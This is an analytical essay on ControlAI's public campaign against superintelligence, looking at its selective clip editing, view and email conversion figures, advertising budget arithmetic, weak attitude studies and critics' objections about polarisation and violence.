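Leahy said that he doesn't know, and that this is why it's dangerous. He compared the situation to driving in thick fog, knowing there is a cliff somewhere, and said we should stop or crawl so slowly that we can't fall off. Beasley loved the image. But a company couldn't tell from it which training run would break the law, and it offers crawling as an alternative to stopping. Democracy Now! reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies asked the American government to support tools that could "deliberately pace" development, which sounds more like crawling than stopping.

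For legal purposes, ControlAI borrows a definition from a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. As Leahy paraphrases it, the definition covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. He admits that this is broad, and that the bill itself asked only for testing and research. Another problem is that the definition describes what a finished system can do, while Leahy says that once such a system exists it is already too late. He proposes regulating the steps that lead there, especially AI that builds better AI without human help. I think his ban would have to rely mostly on those rules in practice, and the text wasn't ready when he spoke to Beasley.

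Beasley doubted that any of this would pass without a disaster on the scale of 9/11. Leahy replied that AI produces a warning shot every two months and nothing happens, because somebody has to do 99% of the work beforehand. The American civil rights movement spent decades preparing for the moment when Rosa Parks could set off a mass protest. Leahy's argument is a good answer to people who want to wait for a disaster, but Beasley could still be right that one is necessary.

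The German host worried that regulation would leave the technology in the hands of a few big companies. Leahy called this "a huge problem" and said that democratic governments should oversee the technology, because companies can't be both player and referee. He conceded that Western democracies are weak, and he had no real plan for making them stronger.

Leahy asks listeners to write to their representatives through ControlAI's website. A former congressman told him that the handbook for new members shows a typical week with 25 minutes for reading or learning. Leahy concludes that if citizens don't tell lawmakers about superintelligence, nobody will.

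### How a clip is made

ControlAI cuts recordings down to one quotable claim and posts each clip with a caption naming the speaker. In a clip posted to Bluesky on 2 November, Senator Bernie Sanders compared AI to a meteor coming towards the planet (ControlAI, 2025). The next day's clip featured Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, saying that developing AI is more like growing an organism than writing code. On 4 November, Geoffrey Hinton explained that people had always been in charge of the steam engine and that AI "isn't like that." Not every post includes a call to action, but one announcing a new supporter on 11 November linked to the campaign statement.

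Editing has changed what Leahy seems to mean. The German interview opens with a trailer of his remarks, in which he says "Whether AI wipes us all out or not is not my problem", adds that he wants more money, and a moment later mentions dinner with Amodei and talks with Sam Altman. In the full interview, he is imitating people he calls nihilists, one of two types he describes in Silicon Valley, and he declines to say which type any particular person is. A viewer of the trailer could easily think he was describing Amodei and Altman. The title also changes his forecast, from a point of no return that he thought "quite possible within the next 18 months" to a statement that we have 18 months left.

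The clip that got Leahy onto Beasley's show has the same problem. In it, he says that none of his friends has children and asks how hard you need to abuse a mammal to get that result. He said this at a Nexus Institute conference in Amsterdam, after the other speakers had talked for more than an hour without making progress. He told Beasley that he is no expert on fertility, that falling birth rates correlate with everything, and that the cause is "shockingly unclear". But the introduction to the same episode includes the claim that "Tech is to blame".

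### Quoted or on board

ControlAI's feed includes both supporters of its campaign and people who have only said something useful to it. John McDonnell, a British MP, and the peers Lord Goldsmith and Lord Robathan signed the campaign statement in November 2025, and ControlAI announced each of them as a new supporter. King Charles did not sign it, but he appeared in the feed on 9 November because he had given Huang a copy of his speech to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In that speech he called it a "clear imperative" to keep AI safe, which does not imply support for a ban.

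Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, comes closer. In posts on 11 and 12 November, he says that nobody should ever build smarter-than-human AI that can improve itself, act with complete autonomy or set its own goals. But he is objecting to certain features, and a company could leave them out and still build an extremely powerful system. Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk, but in one of the clips he is more hopeful than the campaign, predicting that countries will work together to stop AI taking over because none of them wants it. The captions don't describe any of these men as supporters, but someone scrolling past a famous face on a campaign's account may assume he is one.

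Another difficulty is that ControlAI uses clips of AI executives' warnings as evidence, even though Leahy told Democracy Now! that the companies' published risk ratings are "all marketing" and told the German host that executives say whatever makes them money. ControlAI's founder thinks extinction is a poor sales pitch, but Cal Newport, a computer science professor, calls the executives' talk of catastrophe misleading in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). Leahy's claim that investors value these companies on the assumption that AI will replace all human labour gives Newport some support. Executives who warn about superintelligence are also telling investors that they expect to build something that powerful. Clips of Hinton are better evidence, because he left Google in 2023 and has no model to sell.

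## How many people the videos reached and what viewers did

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer, in its reprint of The Washington Post's report, compares this with 1.6 million views for a single paid collaboration and 1.8 million for the SciShow episode. ControlAI's older home page, *Fighting to keep humanity in control*, lists more than 150 million views of its content on AI risk. In their plan for a $50 million budget, Miotti and colleagues put the current reach at about 200 million impressions, including both advertisements and unpaid posts.

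| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | Views of every video on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and early 2026 |
| 1.6 million | Views of one paid video on a creator's channel |
| 1.8 million | Views of the SciShow episode |
| More than 20 million | Subscribers of the creators who made 14 videos with ControlAI, whether or not they watched |
| More than 150 million | "Views" of ControlAI's content, probably as of 2025 |
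| About 200 million | Impressions, paid and unpaid, as of April 2026 |

These figures can all be true. The two big creator videos total 3.4 million views, about 2% of the 150 million, so nearly all the rest must come from other creators' videos, advertisements and social media clips. ControlAI doesn't define a view on that page, and some platforms count one as soon as a post appears on a screen. The 150 million is therefore probably closer to a count of impressions than of people who watched a whole film, and it certainly isn't 150 million different people.

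The number of people ControlAI says it informs is much smaller than the number of impressions. In March 2026 ControlAI said it helps "hundreds of thousands of people" understand the risk, and by August it said on its new home page that it informs "millions". A million people would be one for every 200 impressions.

### From a view to an email

The best figure for what viewers did comes from the Siliconversations video about the 17-second email. According to *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, the video led to at least 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5%. The same numbers appear in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, probably by Michaël Trazzi, who had talked to ControlAI's staff. The numbers are second-hand, and nobody outside ControlAI seems to have checked them.

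The commenter adds that the Rational Animations film produced fewer emails from a much bigger audience, though he gives no number. Like the essay, he attributes this to how single-mindedly Siliconversations asked for the email. This is plausible, but the audiences also differed. Someone who clicks on a title promising a 17-second trick is already somewhat willing to act, while many people watch Rational Animations for the animation. The commenter also points out that the larger audience may include people who do useful work years later, which nobody can measure yet.

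The 2.5% is a ratio of emails to views, which isn't quite the share of viewers who acted, because one person can send several emails. Across all of ControlAI's campaigns, about 30,000 people have sent about 200,000 messages, nearly seven each. If Siliconversations' viewers also averaged nearly seven, only about 300 of them wrote, or 0.4% of views. The true figure is probably between 0.4% and 2.5%, since many people's totals will include responses to later requests.

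Even the low end of that range is much better than ControlAI's average. The old home page lists 50,000 messages and 150 million views, or one message per 3,000 views. Nothing ControlAI has published suggests that the two big creator videos matched Siliconversations' rate, which would have produced 85,000 emails from those videos alone, more than half of all the messages ControlAI counted up to January 2026.

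### Where 200,000 messages came from

The total rose from those 50,000 messages to more than 160,000 by the end of January 2026 and more than 200,000 by April. Most went to American lawmakers. The number of people contacting lawmakers is harder to track because ControlAI has changed what it counts. In September 2025, on *Write to your MP*, ControlAI invited visitors to join over 3,000 people who had contacted their MP. By December, on *Mail your MP*, a tool for sending a paper letter, it invited them to join over 20,000 people who had contacted "their lawmakers". The later figure appears to include Americans, so comparing the two doesn't measure growth in Britain.

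ControlAI put the number of people who had sent messages at "30,000+" in its report on the period to January and at "over 30k" in April, while the number of messages rose by about 40,000. Because the counts of people are rounded, several thousand more could have joined, but existing supporters seem to have written many of the extra messages.

ControlAI also prompts its supporters by email, without a video. It has about 180,000 email subscribers, and when it asks them to contact a lawmaker, about 2% of them, or 3,600 people, do so. Around 2,000 supporters have also agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a ControlAI newsletter issue about OpenAI's safety team, includes a request near the top to contact lawmakers. A video may have led some of these people to subscribe, in which case it deserves part of the credit for messages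 they sent months later.

ControlAI could probably settle much of this itself. The link in that newsletter has tags that identify the issue and show that the reader came from an email. Campaigners usually use such tags to track where their supporters come from. A table showing how many messages each video led to would be more useful to donors than the figure of 150 million views.

### Whether lawmakers noticed

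The messages seem to have won over few politicians directly. In May 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's British campaign with eight others. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and they declare this conflict of interest. They estimate that British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails and that the emails produced five to ten of the campaign's 125 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. By comparison, about half of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff signed afterwards.

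An email costs ControlAI almost nothing, though, and it may make a meeting easier to get. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that once 40 to 50 British politicians had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and MPs found it easier to get involved. These changes happened together, so it's hard to tell how much the emails contributed.

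*AI safety we are not getting through*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that emailing MPs isn't enough because campaigns already send them so many emails. It recommends going to an MP's constituency surgery, where any constituent can talk to the MP in person for 10 to 15 minutes. Few people will do that after watching a video, but one visit probably has as much effect as many emails.

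Mass letter-writing has worked before. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs from 2005, and the UK government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. More than 100 organisations backed that campaign, and the public already knew about the problem. ControlAI has mobilised less than a sixth as many people, mostly outside the UK. A recent Greenpeace campaign is less encouraging, as its volunteers collected 223,737 pledges of support from voters but generated only 10,315 emails to candidates, fewer than one for every 20 pledges.

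### What $16 million of advertising would buy

Miotti and colleagues would spend $16 million of a $50 million budget on advertising space. They put YouTube's average price per thousand impressions (CPM) at about $9, with a range from $3 to $23. At the prices in that range, $16 million would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions.

Under their rule, a person needs to see each of the three messages seven to ten times, which means 21 to 30 advertisements if each carries one message. The table applies this to about 267 million American adults, the number implied by the plan's arithmetic, and assumes that all the money is spent in the United States.

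| CPM | Impressions for $16 million | Average per adult | Adults who could see 21 to 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 5.3 billion | 20 | 178 to 254 million |
| $9 | 1.8 billion | 7 | 59 to 85 million |
| $23 | 0.7 billion | 3 | 23 to 33 million |

So the money wouldn't be enough to teach the whole country all three messages, even at the lowest price. At the average price, it could reach between a fifth and a third of adults often enough, for 19 to 27 cents each. The plan uses a cautious total of 800 million impressions, enough to show three advertisements to every adult or thirty to a tenth of adults. The second option makes more sense if the rule about repetition is right, because almost nobody would remember any of the three messages after seeing each one once.

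The plan assumes that 60% of advertising money goes to the United States, but doesn't make clear whether the $16 million is the American share or the worldwide total. If it is the total, the American figures in the table fall by 40%, and the 2 billion American impressions that Miotti and colleagues hope for would require a CPM of about $4.80, roughly half the average they quote.

A bigger problem is that an impression doesn't count as an exposure under the rule if the viewer looks away, so a person who looks away from two advertisements out of three needs to be shown three times as many. Miotti and colleagues also expect diminishing returns as they spend more. In their worst case, 30 times the spending would buy only four times the impressions, although they think 10 to 15 times the impressions is more likely.

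ControlAI predicts that the campaign would increase its supporters from 180,000 to 2 million within a year. At the present action rate of 2%, each request would then get 40,000 people to write. But ControlAI says only that it's safe to assume the rate won't fall tenfold, so it could still fall a lot. At 0.2%, 2 million supporters would yield 4,000 letter-writers, barely more than the 3,600 it gets now. Part of that drop could easily happen, because the people who join first are usually the keenest.

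Even 40,000 people would average only about 90 in each of the 435 U.S. House districts. Miotti and colleagues therefore want to concentrate on a few states, perhaps swing states, where electoral campaigns might notice. That seems sensible. They could try it in one or two states with their present list before they receive $50 million.

### Whether minds changed

There appears to be no published controlled test comparing people who watched ControlAI's videos with similar people who didn't. View counts can't replace such a test because, as Martin Percy complained in a forum discussion about ranking AI safety channels, YouTube measures exposure, not effectiveness. In the same discussion, lucia suggested tracking separately how many people a video reaches, how they engage with it, whether their knowledge or attitudes change, and what they do. ControlAI has published numbers for reach and action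 but not for attitudes. The emails don't show that the videos changed attitudes, since the people who sent them may already have been worried about AI.

The nearest thing to a test used short texts instead of videos. Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four readings about AI risk, each taking about three minutes. He recruited 80 of them through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and the other 20 were friends and family. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

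These results are encouraging for ControlAI, but they are weak evidence. Wilson had no group that read something else, and he asked people whether the text had changed their minds instead of measuring their views before and after. Readers can usually guess what answer the person asking would like, especially if he is a friend. He also didn't check whether the concern lasted a week. He mistakenly cites an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the readings had a moderate impact on concern. The number comes from comparing the four texts with one another, so it measures how much they differed, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

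A story about people gradually losing control scored highest in Wilson's study, and a technical explanation of why AI takes its goals literally scored lowest. The samples were small, so this is only weak evidence that stories work better. Drew Spartz of the Species channel has reached a similar view from experience. His retitled "murder" video got 10 million views, several times as many as either of ControlAI's big collaborations, and he has since moved towards stories about how AI might take over because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Stories may well hold attention better, but that doesn't mean people believe them more.

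Polling gives some reason to doubt that people are unworried about extinction simply because they haven't heard of the risk. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, told The Washington Post that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. People who rank extinction last may still think it possible. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI.

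Wilson concludes that people haven't grasped the implications and that outreach can fix this, and ControlAI would presumably agree. But the figures also fit another explanation, that some people have heard the warning, find it fairly believable, and still don't think about it much, as with nuclear war. Repeating the warning might help with that too, by keeping the subject in front of them, but that effect would be harder to measure than whether the videos informed people.

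Short advertisements can also leave out the argument that AI is dangerous. In *rcc's Shortform* (November 2026), rcc criticised an advertisement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another group that warns of extinction. The advertisement says that superintelligence threatens everything we love, but doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous. In rcc's view, it therefore persuades people only that extinction is bad, which they already thought. A reader named Caleb Biddulph replied that it seemed fine to him, since plenty of people distrust AI companies and know the idea of AI killing everyone. A reminder is enough if Biddulph is right, but if rcc is right, ControlAI's 21 to 30 advertisements need to include at least some of the argument that its explainers take many minutes to make.

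### Objections to alarming the public

Some people who share ControlAI's fear think that spreading it will make things worse. On LessWrong, a reader of the $50 million plan argued that warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, because people who heard AI was dangerous decided to build it themselves. He said governments will also race to build AI if they are convinced it could be a superweapon. He wanted a movement that sides with the public against elites and is ready to overrule them.

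One of the plan's authors replied that Sam Altman started a company because he is an entrepreneur and that Dario Amodei was already an AI researcher, so both did what they would have done anyway. The author also argued that governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution, and that a superintelligence nobody can control wouldn't give power to whoever built it. The reader answered that, by the same logic, politicians will seek power because that is what politicians do. He has a point, since the author attributes the bad examples to people's jobs but then expects better of people whose job is politics. Another commenter, who had talked to two state-level politicians, found one quite sane and the other worried about America winning the race.

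The author's more fundamental reply was that he starts from the need for a ban and works backwards. He is sure that everyone dies without one, and the only plan he has seen for a robust ban involves mass awareness, so he doesn't try to add up the possible side effects. This is reasonable if he is right that the alternative is certain death, because a faster race would then do little additional harm. But the side effects matter a great deal to anyone who thinks humanity has a fair chance without a ban, especially since the authors give their plan a 90% chance of failing.

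Readers also objected that the text didn't justify the 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year promised in the post's original title. Others said that people on the forum give probabilities based on gut feeling all the time. An author explained that two of them had separately guessed about 10%, rising to 30% for $500 million. He had started by estimating the odds of getting past each obstacle, but stopped because adding more obstacles always lowers the answer. ControlAI changed the title.

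The plan lists six obstacles, from keeping a good internal culture to getting an international ban that China either joins or can't defy. For a 10% chance of overall success, the campaign would need an average chance of 68% of clearing each obstacle, given that it had cleared the earlier ones. At 50% each, the overall chance would be under 2%. An estimate of 68% looks optimistic for making extinction one of the ten most important political issues in America and two or three other major countries, and even more optimistic for getting the ban. The agreement between the two guesses is weak evidence because the guessers work together and share most of their assumptions.

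Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability. She told The Washington Post that funding for the opposing AI camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She thinks this weakens policy just when the effects of AI on civil rights need more attention.

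Miotti and colleagues argue that extinction shouldn't divide people the way abortion and marijuana do, because hardly anyone wants to die. Campaigns on those issues cost hundreds of millions, they say, because each side has to outspend the other. ControlAI describes its American work as strictly non-partisan, and its British record supports this. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. When asked whether more money for ControlAI would provoke more lobbying from AI companies, a co-author of the plan said the companies already spend hundreds of millions and would keep sowing doubt regardless.

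People who agree that extinction is bad can still fight over whether it's likely and what to give up to prevent it, as they do over climate change. The industry-backed political groups that attack "doomers" have already started that fight. ControlAI also has no real answer to Hickok's worry about civil rights, because its staff deliberately avoid such issues.

The most serious accusation is that the message could lead to violence. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the suspect's name had posts about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

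Lehane and Sacks have reasons to want the warnings to stop, and a post about a book doesn't show that the book caused an attack. ControlAI didn't write the book, and what it asks of its audience is peaceful and mundane. But telling tens of millions of people, dozens of times each, that a few companies may kill their children will reach some who are unstable, and the plan doesn't mention them. Giving frightened people something lawful to do probably helps. ControlAI could reasonably add a plain condemnation of violence to its advertisements, with little downside.
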